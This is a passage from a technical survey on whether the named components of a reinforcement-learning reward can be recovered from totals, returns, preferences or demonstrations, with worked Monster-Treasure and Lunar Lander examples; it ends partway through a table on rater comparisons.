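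Skalse and colleagues prove a more general version of this problem for rewards that can depend on the next state. A learner that knows only the Q-values in one environment can arrive at a reward function that fits them perfectly but gives arbitrary expected rewards wherever a new environment's transitions differ. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restricts the learned reward to a function of the current state alone to remove unwanted shaping. Its guarantee also requires a condition on how the environment's states lead to one another. A reward restricted in this way cannot directly represent a component that penalizes an action, such as one for the fuel used by firing an engine.

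## When components can be recovered from summed returns

The total reward alone barely constrains its components, but extra assumptions can rule out most of the possible decompositions. The most useful assumptions specify which parts of the state each component depends on. Those parts also have to vary separately in the data.

### Components with separate variables

Suppose a lander's "fuel" component depends only on engine power x and its "angle" component only on tilt y, so the total is f(x) + g(y). If the data contain every combination of x and y, they determine both components up to a constant. To see why, take any other pair f′ and g′ with the same total:

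```
f(x) + g(y)   = f′(x) + g′(y)
f′(x) − f(x)  = g(y) − g′(y)
```

The left-hand side of the second line does not depend on y, and the right-hand side does not depend on x. Both sides therefore equal some constant c, so f′ = f + c and g′ = g − c.

Some combinations can be missing as long as a chain of comparisons, each changing only one variable, links all the values. For example, the totals for low power while level, high power while level, and high power while tilted are enough to predict the total for low power while tilted.

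The remaining constant is harmless in a task that never ends, because it changes a component's value equally for every action. It can matter when actions affect how long an episode lasts. At γ = 0.99, an extra point per step adds 39.5 to the discounted return over 50 steps and 63.4 over 100 steps. Moving that point from "angle" to "fuel" would change the difference between a 50-step flight and a 100-step flight by about 24 points in each component. A designer can remove the constant by specifying a case where the component is zero, such as the fuel penalty when the engines are off.

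### Components that share a variable

Now suppose both components also depend on a variable z, so the total is f(x,z) + g(y,z). For any fixed value of z, the proof above still applies, but the constant can be different for each value. The alternatives are therefore

f′(x,z) = f(x,z) + h(z) and g′(y,z) = g(y,z) − h(z),

and every function h gives the same total. The components are identifiable only up to a function of the shared variable.

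Monster-Treasure has this structure, with x as the treasure's position, y as the monster's and z as the agent's. Assuming that each component depends only on the agent and one object rules out all four trivial splits in the previous section, because each has a component that depends on the wrong object. But "treasure" could still include an arbitrary bonus based on the agent's position if "monster" subtracts the same amount. If both components depend on the entire state, z is the entire state and the assumption rules out nothing.

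Decision theorists have studied the same problem in models of human preferences. In an example from *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012), one term of a sum assigns 10 to one value of a shared attribute and 5 to another. Subtracting 5 from the first number and adding 5 to the second reverses the apparent preference. Making the opposite changes in the other term keeps the person's preferences between complete outcomes the same.

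The usual solution, attributed to Peter Fishburn, is to choose a default value for each attribute and require g to be zero whenever y has its default value. For Monster-Treasure, a good default is a grid with no monster. If the data include such grids, the total on them is the treasure component.

A poor default gives a unique but misleading decomposition. Suppose the default is a monster in the top-left corner. The "monster" component must then be zero even when the agent touches the monster there, so "treasure" must include the −2 penalty whenever the agent is in that corner. To keep the total correct, "monster" becomes +2 when the agent is in the corner and the monster is somewhere else.

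### Variables that move together

If y is always the same one-to-one function of x in the data, any function of x can move from one component to the other, so the data determine only their sum. A well-trained lander might come close to this because it slows down in much the same way on every descent. Its height and speed would be closely linked, so it would be hard to tell from its successful flights how much of the reward depends on each, and easier to tell from clumsier flights.

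Statisticians call this problem concurvity in additive models, which predict an outcome by adding up a separate function of each input. *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, a 2023 paper, points out that any functions that sum to zero at every data point can be added to a solution without changing its predictions.

Near-duplicate inputs make components almost as hard to recover as exact duplicates do. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) describe a simulation in which the outcome depends on an input X₅, which is the square of another input, X₃, plus a little noise. Models that used X₅ had an average test error of 0.528, and models that used X₃ had one of 0.539. This difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, so prediction error gives little reason to prefer the correct explanation.

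Components can still be identified when inputs are correlated, as long as every combination of inputs has some chance of occurring. Ferrere, Gamboa and Loubes (2026), in *Minimax Additive Regression under Unknown Dependent Designs*, prove this for inputs whose joint probability density p has a positive lower bound. They require each component to average zero, which removes the free constants. Their inequalities imply that the summed squared error of the components is at most (p_max/p_min)³ times the squared error of the total. If the most common combinations are ten times as dense as the rarest, this worst-case bound allows the components' squared error to be 1,000 times that of the total, so an accurate total is weak evidence of accurate components.

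### The functional ANOVA decomposition

The functional ANOVA decomposition is a standard way to choose one split of a function among the many possible. It writes the function as a constant, a main effect for each variable, and interaction terms for combinations of variables. Each term captures only what terms with fewer variables cannot. For a total of the form f(x,z) + g(y,z), this gives:

F = F₀ + F_x + F_y + F_z + F_xz + F_yz

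When the inputs are independent, the main effects can be calculated from averages. For example, F_x(x) is the average of F for that value of x, minus the overall average F₀. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) describes how to calculate the terms for dependent inputs. The decomposition is still unique in that case if the density has positive upper and lower bounds. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) uses weaker conditions, one of which excludes inputs that are perfect functions of one another.

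Terms containing x must come from f and those containing y from g, but F₀ and F_z could come from either. The decomposition isolates this ambiguous part of the total but does not show which component it belongs to.

The functional ANOVA decomposition is unique partly because of a convention. A reward of 1 point when either of a lander's legs touches the ground can also be described as 1 point per leg, minus 1 point if both touch. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) uses similar examples to show that one function can have seemingly contradictory explanations. Its algorithm repeatedly moves averages out of the interaction terms and into the main effects until every row and column of each interaction table averages zero. If all four combinations of leg contacts are equally common, the lander's reward becomes an average of 0.75, plus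 0.25 for each leg that touches and minus 0.25 for each that doesn't, plus 0.25 if exactly one leg touches and minus 0.25 otherwise.

The values of the recovered components depend on how often each case occurs. Suppose reaching a treasure gives 2 points and every other step gives 0. If the agent reaches a treasure on a quarter of its steps, the component that averages zero is +1.5 at a treasure and −0.5 elsewhere. If it reaches one on a tenth of its steps, those values become +1.8 and −0.2, even though the reward function is the same. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) also notes that the decomposition depends on the chosen probability distribution.

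All these results assume that the variables are already known. An agent that sees only camera images would have to learn them first. *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, an algorithm can sort hidden variables into four blocks according to whether actions control them and whether they affect rewards. The algorithm can recover each block as a whole, but not necessarily the individual variables inside it. In the paper's driving example, the car's speed and position belong to the same block, so the proof does not guarantee that a "speed" component can be separated from a "position" component.

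### One equation per episode

Many tasks provide even less information, because the only reward is a single return given at the end of each episode. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, give the example of scoring a whole car journey instead of every moment of driving. The learner knows which states and actions occurred, but it knows only the sum of their rewards.

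In the simplest case, each type of event has a fixed weight and there is no discounting. An episode with n_T treasures and n_M monsters then gives one equation, G = n_T w_T + n_M w_M. Writing the event counts of all episodes as the rows of a matrix N gives

G = Nw.

The returns determine the weights if and only if N has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. If N lacks full column rank, there is a non-zero vector v with Nv = 0, so w and w + v give identical returns. Full column rank rules out any such v, so different weights give different returns.

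| Episode | Treasures | Monsters | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Episodes A, B and C show only that w_T + w_M = 0. The weights could be 2 and −2, 50 and −50, or both zero, and more episodes with equal counts would not determine which. Episode D shows that w_T = 2, so w_M = −2.

Full rank may not be enough when returns are noisy. An episode with 10 treasures and 9 monsters would also separate the weights, because its return is w_T + 9(w_T + w_M). But any error in the estimated sum of the weights would be multiplied by nine in the estimate of w_T.

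A learning algorithm may estimate component weights even when the data do not determine them. Efroni and colleagues use ridge regression, which fits the returns while penalising large weights. Suppose a treasure adds 2 and a monster subtracts 1, and episodes A, B and C contain one, two and three of each, giving returns of 1, 2 and 3. With a small penalty, ridge regression estimates both weights at about 0.5, so a monster appears to add half a point. The paper's error bound does not rule this out, because it guarantees good accuracy only for combinations of events that the data cover well.

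The agent can still learn to act well. Efroni and colleagues prove that its cumulative shortfall from the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes.

### Spreading a return over time

Return decomposition methods turn a return at the end of an episode into a reward for each step, so that the agent can learn faster which actions helped. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), an influential early method, trains a network to predict the final return at every step. The new reward is the change in that prediction from one step to the next. These rewards add up to the final prediction because the intermediate predictions cancel out.

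The table shows an episode of Monster-Treasure in which the agent receives its return only at the end. RUDDER's network predicts only the sum of the "treasure" and "monster" columns, which are one possible breakdown of that prediction.

| Moment | Treasure | Monster | Predicted return | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Takes the short route | 1.6 | −0.5 | 1.1 | +0.3 |
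| Touches the monster | 1.6 | −2.0 | −0.4 | −1.5 |
| Reaches the treasure | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | +0.4 |

The new rewards sum to 0, the correct return, but they don't show the value of a treasure. The agent gets only 0.4 for reaching a treasure worth 2, because the network had already predicted most of that reward.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that, without discounting, spreading the return in this way preserves the optimal policies as long as the new rewards add up to the original return in every episode. They call a redistribution optimal if the agent never has any further reward to expect. The expected new reward is then the difference between two consecutive Q-values:

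q^π(s_t,a_t) − q^π(s_{t−1},a_{t−1})

It depends on the previous step and the policy π, so unlike a reward component, it is generally not a function of the current state and action alone.

Spreading a return over time and splitting it by component are separate problems. An episode's rewards can be laid out in a grid with one row for each of T time steps and one column for each of K components. RUDDER assigns a total to each row. In the example, it assigns −1.5 to the collision, but this could be −1.5 for "monster" and 0 for "treasure", or −3 and +1.5. The column totals, here +2 and −2, give each component's reward for the whole episode, but not when it was earned. Even if both sets of totals are known, (T − 1)(K − 1) entries can still be chosen freely, which is three in this example and 792 for a 100-step episode with nine components.

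Another approach is to learn a reward for each state and action directly, by making the predicted rewards sum to the observed return. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, do this with a random sample of k steps from each episode of length T. They multiply the sum of the sampled rewards by T/k to estimate the return. They prove that this is equivalent, on average, to fitting the full sum with an extra penalty on rewards that vary within an episode:

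penalty = T² · Var(predicted reward) · (1/k) · [1 − (k − 1)/(T − 1)]

Sampling every step removes the penalty. If only one step is sampled and all episodes have the same length T, the best prediction for a state and action is the average return of the episodes that contain them, divided by T. A useless step that often occurs in successful episodes then receives a positive reward.

Ren and colleagues say that the problem is ill-posed because there are far fewer returns than steps, and they use the penalty to favour smooth rewards. But collecting more episodes would not always solve the problem. In a deterministic task with a fixed starting state and no discounting, potential-based shaping leaves every episode's return unchanged if the potential is zero in the starting and terminal states, so we cannot tell from the returns whether the agent earned its reward on entering an intermediate state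 or on leaving it.

Later methods use other assumptions to choose among the possible ways to spread the return. *Align-RUDDER* (2020) learns from a few demonstrations, and *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) uses a statistical model of how rewards are related. *RREDCoT* (2026) divides the reward for a language model's answer among segments of its reasoning. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) splits a team's reward by both time step and agent, which adds a third dimension to the grid.

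*Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to dividing an episode's return both among time steps and into named components. A language model writes code that measures several aspects of performance at each step, and a neural network turns these measurements into one reward for that step. Training compares only the sum of these rewards with the episode's return. The names therefore describe the network's inputs, and the reward need not be a sum of one term per name. On some tasks, agents trained this way did better than agents trained on the true per-step rewards, so high scores do not show that a method has recovered the original reward.

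### Preferences and demonstrations

People often cannot give an episode a numerical score, but they can say which of two episodes is better or demonstrate the task. Skalse and colleagues work out what unlimited data of these kinds would still leave unknown about the total reward. Their results assume that people choose exactly as the behavioural model predicts.

| Data | What remains unknown about the total reward |
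|---|---|
| The exact return of every possible episode | Shaping by a potential that is zero in all starting states |
| Noisy comparisons between episodes | Shaping by a potential that is equal in all starting states |
| The choices of an expert who takes better actions more often | Shaping by any potential, and how an action's reward varies with the next state if its average stays the same |
| The set of optimal actions in each state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |

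None of the data sources can be used to recover the reward for transitions that can never happen, but all of them determine which policies are optimal in the original environment. Named components have a further ambiguity, because reward can be moved from one to another without changing their sum.

Comparisons also make the rank condition stricter, because they depend only on differences between returns. In a common model, a person prefers episode A to episode B with probability

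P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G_A − G_B)).

People prefer an episode whose return is 1 point higher about 73% of the time. Suppose three episodes have (treasure, monster) counts of (1,0), (2,1) and (3,2). Their exact returns would determine both weights. But any two of them differ by as many treasures as monsters, so comparisons between them reveal only the sum of the weights. If a treasure is worth 2 and a monster −2, all three episodes have a return of 2 and people have no preference between them, just as they would if treasures and monsters were both worth nothing.

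The noise in people's choices shows how large the difference between two returns is, but only if the model assumes the right amount of noise. If people are less consistent than the model predicts, all the estimated weights will be too small by the same factor. If they always choose the better episode, a single comparison shows which return is higher but not by how much.

Demonstrations are less informative about when rewards occur. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for the rewards that fit a somewhat random expert's choices. For any function v of the state, exactly one reward function explains those choices and has v as its value function:

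R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here λ measures how random the expert's choices are. In a grid with 25 cells and four actions, the reward function has 100 unknown numbers. The expert's choice probabilities determine 75 of them, because the four probabilities in each cell must sum to 1. The remaining 25 are the values of v. If the expert walks to a treasure and v is set to zero everywhere, the reward function favors each step toward the treasure. Another choice of v would put all the reward at the treasure.

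Cao and colleagues also show how to resolve this ambiguity. If the expert has the same reward function under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, the demonstrations can determine the reward up to a constant. Either change alters how future rewards affect the expert's choices, which helps separate them from immediate rewards. However, this method recovers only the total reward and cannot split it into components.

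Changing the weights can separate the components. If t + m is known from one set of data and t + 0.1m from another, subtracting them gives 0.9m, which determines m and therefore t. In general, K components require K linearly independent sets of known weights. However, anyone who can change the weights in a reward function usually has its components already. When the reward comes from human judgement, asking for a separate label for each component is often simpler.

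## Methods that search for components in an unlabelled total

A learning algorithm that has only the total reward, and no information about which variables each component depends on, needs another way to choose among the decompositions that fit. It can score decompositions by a criterion of how desirable they are and search for the highest score. Researchers have based criteria on whether an agent can earn each component separately, whether the components favour different actions, and how few features of the state each component needs. The resulting components are numbered rather than named, and their meaning depends on the criterion.

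### Rewards an agent can earn separately

Grimm and Singh compare reward components to resources. An agent that pursues one resource should collect a lot of it and little of the others. Let π_j be the best policy for component j alone, and let U_i(π_j) be the expected discounted reward from component i under that policy. The score, averaged over starting states, is

J = Σ_i U_i(π_i) − Σ_{i≠j} U_i(π_j).

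The first sum favours components worth pursuing, and the second penalises overlap between them. Suppose an agent has to take either prize A or prize B, each worth 10, and the episode then ends.

| Split into two components | First sum | Overlap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prize each | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Equal shares | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| All in one | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The criterion finds the intended split here because the agent can't collect both prizes. If collecting either prize always brought the other, a split with one component per prize would also score 0. So the criterion can't separate rewards that always arrive together, even if they mean different things.

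To produce a decomposition, a neural network outputs a number F_i(s) for each component, and a softmax function turns these numbers into shares of the total:

R_i(s) = R(s) · exp(F_i(s)) / Σ_j exp(F_j(s))

The shares are positive and sum to 1, so the components always add up to the total. Every component also has the same sign as the total, and all of them are zero wherever the total is zero. The formula therefore rules out arbitrary transfers on empty squares, but also the correct split when an agent reaches a treasure and a monster in the same step. In the Lunar Lander example from the first section, shaping contributed 2.5 points and the engine −0.3, but this network could only divide the total of 2.2 into positive parts.

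Calculating the score requires running every component's policy from the same starting state. The algorithm therefore returns the environment to a state it has visited before, runs each policy for ten steps, adjusts the shares to raise the score, and repeats this from other states. Returning to an earlier state is possible in a simulator but usually not on a physical robot. At γ = 0.99, ten steps cover only about a tenth of the total discount weight, so the score mostly reflects rewards that the policies collect quickly.

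Grimm and Singh first tested the method on a 5×5 grid with a prize in each corner. After collecting a prize, the agent moves to a random square. With four components, a successful run assigned one corner to each. With three, the two top corners shared a component and each bottom corner had its own. With two, each component covered half of the grid. All four prizes are the same kind, so the components represent places rather than types of reward.

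Some runs collapsed into trivial components. The run mentioned earlier put all four prizes into a single component, and another put three prizes into one component and the fourth into a second, leaving two components empty. A component can get stuck at zero because its policy then has no reward to learn from and may never reach the prizes that the component could reward. Grimm and Singh made collapses much rarer by giving extra weight to whichever component had the lowest value. They also trained four decompositions and kept the one with the highest score. This selection doesn't require knowing the true components, but because of it the published decompositions don't show how reliable a single run is.

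They then divided the rewards of three Atari games, Pacman, Seaquest and Assault, into between two and eight components. To interpret the results, they played randomly for 100,000 steps and mapped where the player (or, in Assault, the player's laser) was when each component produced a reward. The components mostly corresponded to different regions of the screen. Preprocessing may have contributed to this, because the researchers clipped all rewards to between 0 and 1, which removes penalties and makes small and large rewards look the same.

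In every game, the component with the largest share of a reward received at least 95% of it on average. Grimm and Singh prove that, under certain conditions, the best decomposition gives each reward entirely to one component. However, a decomposition that gave every reward to the same component would average 100%, so a high average does not show that the division is meaningful.

The researchers also trained an agent that could choose only among the components' policies. In Seaquest and Assault, it improved faster than an ordinary DQN agent but reached a lower final score. When they changed the games so that only one part of the screen gave rewards, it again learned faster than DQN and reached about the same final score. This change suits components that represent places, so the result may not hold for other changes in the reward.

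### Returns that favour different actions

Lin and colleagues (2019) avoid resets by learning the components together with the agent's policy. Their method, DRDRL, predicts a probability distribution for each component's return instead of a single expected value:

1. For each action, every head outputs a distribution for its own component's return.
2. The network combines these into a distribution for the total return, treating the components as independent.
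3. Training moves the combined distribution towards the one implied by the total reward and the predictions for the next state.
4. For each pair of components, an extra training term finds the action that each one favours and pushes the predictions for those two actions apart.

Only the last step discourages trivial decompositions. It expresses the idea that components with different meanings should recommend actions with different consequences.

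The independence assumption can penalise the correct components. Suppose an agent gets one of two 10-point prizes at random, with equal probability. Each prize's return is then either 0 or 10, and the total is always 10. If the network treats the two returns as independent, it predicts a total of 0 a quarter of the time and 20 another quarter. Two components that always return 5 fit the total perfectly, so the third step favours equal shares over the true components. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that returns are usually dependent, but found that a network that modelled the dependence performed much worse.

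They tested the method on six Atari games with two and three components, averaging three runs for each. It outscored Rainbow, a strong variant of DQN, and removing the extra training term changed the scores significantly. These comparisons measure how well the agent plays. The researchers compared the components with the game's actual sources of reward only by looking at examples.

The examples come from Seaquest, where the player's submarine earns points for shooting sharks and rescuing divers. One component was larger when the submarine was near the surface, and the other when it was shooting sharks. When the researchers used only the first component to choose actions, the submarine stayed near the surface. With only the second, it attacked sharks and soon ran out of oxygen.

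The paper associates the first component with rescuing divers, refilling oxygen and surviving. A submarine near the surface may be doing all three, so the examples don't show which of these names is right, and "surface" would fit them just as well.

### Components that need few features

Lin and colleagues (2020) point out that DRDRL can calculate component rewards only for steps taken by its own policy, which makes the components hard to reuse for another agent. Their later method, RD2, learns each component directly as a function of the state and action. Its criterion depends on which features of the state each component needs:

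- The components must add up to the total.
- No component's features may be a subset of another's.
- The features should contain as little information as possible, summed over the components.

In Monster-Treasure, one intended component requires the features {agent, treasure} and the other requires {agent, monster}, so neither set contains the other. In each trivial decomposition, one component's features include all of the other's, so these decompositions fail the criterion.

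A neural network can't easily search through every possible set of features. RD2 therefore learns a mask value m_il between 0 and 1, which multiplies feature l before it reaches component i. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

```
L_sum  = (R − Σ_i R_i)²
L_mini = Σ_i log( Σ_l m_il )
L_div  = −Σ_{i≠j} log( Σ_l max(0, m_il − m_jl) )
```

L_sum makes the components add up to the total. L_mini reduces the masks, so each component uses few features. L_div gives each component some features the others lack.

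The masks are only a rough measure of information. Multiplying a coordinate by 0.1 removes no information, because a later layer can multiply it by 10. Lin and colleagues therefore count a feature as relevant unless its mask is zero. In their Monster-Treasure experiment, both components used the agent's coordinates, although one had a much stronger mask on them than the other.

The learner in that experiment received the six coordinates, the action and the total reward. Its masks converged to the intended sets of features, and its predictions were close to the true components. The paper gives four examples, and subtracting the true components from the predictions gives the errors.

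| What happens | True treasure, monster | Predicted treasure, monster | Errors | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure only | 2.00, 0.00 | 1.85, 0.13 | −0.15, +0.13 | −0.02 |
| Monster only | 0.00, −2.00 | −0.14, −1.86 | −0.14, +0.14 | 0.00 |
| Neither | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.11, −0.15 | +0.11, −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Both | 2.00, −2.00 | 1.92, −1.84 | −0.08, +0.16 | +0.08 |

The most impressive result is in the last row, where the total is 0, as on an empty square, but the network predicts +1.92 and −1.84. It can do this because each component lacks information about the other object, so the treasure component has to output about the same value whether or not a monster is present.

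### What the errors have in common

In every row of the table, the two errors have opposite signs. They nearly cancel in the first three rows and cancel by about half in the last. Some cancellation is expected, because training compares only the sum of the components with the observed reward.

RD2's criterion also permits errors of this kind. As the previous section showed, adding any function h of the agent's position to the treasure component and subtracting it from the monster component leaves the total unchanged. The treasure component still depends only on the agent and the treasure, and the monster component only on the agent and the monster. Neither set of features has grown or become a subset of the other, so the criterion can't rule out this transfer.

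The three training terms don't rule it out either, because L_sum depends only on the total, and L_mini and L_div depend only on the masks. Lin and colleagues propose an alternative to L_div that makes each component's reward hard to predict from the other component's features. This alternative doesn't rule it out either, because both components have access to the agent's position, so adding h makes neither reward harder to predict from the other's features.

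The function h can also depend on the action, because every component takes the action as input. Transferring such an h between components could change or even reverse the bars in an explanation of the agent's decision.

The table is consistent with a transfer based on the agent's position but doesn't prove it, since it contains only four examples and doesn't give the agent's position in any of them. A constant offset can't explain the errors, because the treasure prediction is too high on the empty square and too low in the other three cases. Some other transfer could, for example if the masks still let through a little information about the wrong object. Repeating the predictions with the agent in the same place and the objects moved would help distinguish these explanations, because the errors should stay the same if h is responsible.

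The criterion allows h to be arbitrarily large, so something else must have kept the errors small. A likely reason is that neural networks tend to learn simple functions, and nothing in the data would lead the two components to learn large rewards that cancel.

Small errors can still matter once an agent adds them up over time. If the treasure component were 0.11 on every empty square, as in the table's example, an agent crossing 50 of them would appear to collect 4.3 points of treasure at γ = 0.99, more than twice the value of an actual treasure.

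### Names attached afterwards

In Atari games, RD2 receives only the screen image and the total reward, so its masks change with the position of the objects. The paper shows two examples of each event in UpNDown, a driving game, and Gopher, in which the player defends a garden.

| Event | Total | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpNDown: jumping on a car | 2 | 1.68 and 1.98 | 0.34 and 0.03 |
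| UpNDown: hitting a flag | 3 | 0.13 and 0.35 | 2.85 and 2.78 |
| Gopher: filling a hole | 0.15 | 0.12 and 0.11 | 0.02 and 0.03 |
| Gopher: catching a gopher | 0.8 | 0.21 and 0.24 | 0.61 and 0.59 |

The UpNDown components fit the names "car" and "flag" fairly well. In Gopher, the first component gives about twice as much reward for catching a gopher as for filling a hole, so "holes" would be a misleading name for it, even though it receives most of the reward for filling one. An agent trained on that component alone might learn to chase gophers. Lin and colleagues (2020) support their interpretation with saliency maps, in which the first component responds to the ground and the second to the gopher, but the maps don't show how much reward each component gives for each event.

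The component numbers aren't stable either. In the paper's table, UpNDown's first component is for cars, but in its discussion of saliency maps, the first is for flags and the second for cars. This may be a slip, or the table and the discussion may describe different training runs. Swapping the two components produces an equally good decomposition, so someone has to work out again what each component represents after every run.

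Sources can also differ on the rewards in a game. For UpNDown, Zhang and colleagues list 400 points for a car and 100 for a flag, whereas the RD2 paper gives 2 for a car and 3 for a flag. Rescaling all the rewards in the same way would not reverse their order, so it does not explain the difference. The discrepancy matters because the size of a reward is one of the main clues to which event a component represents.

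RD2 learned faster overall than Rainbow and DRDRL, although it was slower at the beginning, when its component rewards were still noisy. Its faster learning doesn't show that the components were correct. Like drQ, RD2 trains its heads on the action with the highest total value, and an agent trained this way has the same optimal policies however the total is split.

The three criteria define a component differently, as something an agent can pursue without collecting the rest, as a part of the return for which a different action is best, or as a part of the reward that depends on only a few features. The two main toy tasks show how much the resulting components can differ.

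- In the four-corner grid, suppose the only features are the agent's row and column. RD2 would have to write the reward as a function of the row plus a function of the column, because no other pair of feature sets satisfies its rule. A prize that appears only in the corners can't be written this way, so no decomposition satisfies RD2's criterion. Grimm and Singh's method finds four components.
- In Monster-Treasure, Grimm and Singh's softmax assigns 0 to both components when the agent reaches the treasure and the monster together. It therefore can't produce the +2 and −2 that RD2 comes close to recovering.

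Neither method is wrong by its own standard, but someone who sees only the finished components might give them names such as "treasure" without knowing which of these questions they answer.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

Few recent papers seem to search for additive components in a single unlabelled total. Research on control tasks more often starts with components already specified by names, formulas or code. For example, *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) follows Zhang and colleagues in dividing the rewards of six Atari games with hand-written rules. In Pong, one component records points won and the other records points lost.

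Language models now do part of the discovery, but they usually write a new reward instead of dividing an existing one. In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a tree search to improve reward functions written by a language model for 17 control tasks. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) give a language-model agent the training curve for each reward term, along with the scores and error messages of earlier attempts. With the same number of training runs, their system raised success in robot manipulation by 29.9% over the average of the comparison methods. In such systems the code defines what each term means from the start, though a term's name may not describe its code accurately.

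The method of Qu and colleagues in the previous section also starts with names. The language model's code computes about five measurements per task, such as height and stability for a humanoid robot that has to stand up. In that task, the measurements had an average correlation of 0.49 with the true reward, compared with 0.20 for the raw state variables. In a predator-and-prey game, the correlations were only 0.12 and 0.01. The researchers also tried a version that used a simple sum instead of a network to combine the measurements, giving each one a plus or minus sign fitted to the returns. This did worse than the full method but better than learning directly from the episode's return. The simple version has one component per name, but the correlations compare the measurements only with the total reward, so they don't show what each component means.

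*SLAC* (2025) limits the inputs to each value head, as RD2 does, but does not have to infer the rewards. The designer supplies the reward terms for a real robot, such as reaching a location and avoiding obstacles, and the system learns which parts of the robot's action each term depends on. It then hides the other parts from that term's value head.

Other systems divide a total by a fixed rule. *DriveZero* (2026), a driving system from Xiaomi, multiplies six scores between 0 and 1, including comfort and time to collision, so that a good score on one can't make up for a very bad score on another. To train its critic, it splits the product into six named parts in proportion to how far each score falls short of 1. If comfort is 0.6, time to collision is 0.9 and the other scores are 1, the reward is 0.54, leaving aside a constant factor. The shortfalls are 0.4 and 0.1, so "comfort" receives 0.43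 and "time to collision" receives 0.11. If the comfort score then rises to 1, the reward rises to 0.90, but "comfort" falls to 0 because the whole reward goes to "time to collision".

The parts still add up exactly, and the agent's training depends only on their sum. The paper states that these parts don't correspond to separately defined rewards. But someone who saw only a chart of them could easily conclude that the car had stopped getting any reward for comfort, when its comfort score was perfect.

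*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work to the search methods, but it learns from the choices of many agents instead of from one total. The agents act in the same environment with different preferences, such as commuters who differ in how much they care about speed, cost and crowding. The method models each agent's reward as a weighted sum of a few shared functions, plus a fixed offset, and learns both the functions and the weights.

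These functions have no names, and they aren't unique. If φ₁ and φ₂ explain every agent's reward, then so do their sum and difference:

w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ = ½(w₁ + w₂)(φ₁ + φ₂) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)

If φ₁ is "speed" and φ₂ is "cost", the method could equally return "speed plus cost" and "speed minus cost". Tran and colleagues penalise large weights and functions, but suitably scaled mixtures have the same penalty. They want to predict how the agents will behave when the environment changes, and the ambiguity doesn't affect this because every mixture gives each agent the same total reward. To recover "speed" and "cost" themselves, a researcher would need further information, such as how much weight some of the commuters place on each.

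## Human feedback given component by component

A total reward without component labels can be divided in many ways, but people can rule out many of these by judging one component at a time. When a rater says which of two robot clips is smoother, a learning algorithm can use the answer to train only the "smoothness" head. The algorithm can then no longer shift reward freely between "smoothness" and "speed", because doing so would make it predict the rater's answers incorrectly.

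Raters can score a clip on each component, compare two clips on one component, compare two clips overall and give a reason, or mark the events that earned or lost reward, such as a stumble that made the walk less smooth.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The formula in the section on summed returns that turns a difference in return into the probability of a choice is called the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It can also be applied to a single component. Let G_i(A) be the sum of component i's rewards over clip A. The probability that a rater picks A over B on component i is

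P_i(A over B) = σ(β_i [G_i(A) − G_i(B)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

The number β_i measures the rater's consistency. At β_i = 0 the rater guesses, and at very high values the rater almost always picks the better clip.

Head i predicts a return Ĝ_i for each clip. Comparisons on one component train that head, while overall comparisons train the weighted sum:

```
One head:  L_i   = −Σ log σ( Ĝ_i(winner) − Ĝ_i(loser) )
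The sum:   L_sum = −Σ log σ( Σ_i w_i [Ĝ_i(winner) − Ĝ_i(loser)] )
```

The outer sums run over all the comparisons. L_sum depends only on the weighted total, so transfers that preserve this total don't affect it. L_i does change, because it depends on one head alone. With enough answers and a flexible network, L_i is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real ones, which requires

Ĝ_i(A) − Ĝ_i(B) = β_i [G_i(A) − G_i(B)].

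If a chain of comparisons links all the clips, the comparisons fix the head's clip returns up to a scale β_i and a constant c_i, so that Ĝ_i = β_i G_i + c_i. The scale is undetermined because an inconsistent rater judging a large difference makes the same pattern of choices as a consistent rater judging a small one.

L_sum can also train a head in the wrong direction, because it raises the winner's predicted return on every component with a positive weight. If a slow clip wins because it is smooth, L_sum also raises the clip's predicted reward for speed. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, describe this problem in image generators. To fix it, they give the network the result for each quality separately, as a win, a loss or a tie. Their method, trained only on pairs with conflicting results, outperformed the standard method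 trained on randomly chosen pairs.

### Speed against smoothness

Suppose many people answer three questions about two pairs of clips. Inverting σ turns each percentage into a difference in return. For example, 88% corresponds to a difference of ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2.

| Question | Choose A over B | Difference | Choose C over D | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is faster? | 88% | +2 | 95% | +3 |
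| Which is smoother? | 12% | −2 | 27% | −1 |
| Which is better overall? | 27% | −1 | 82% | +1.5 |

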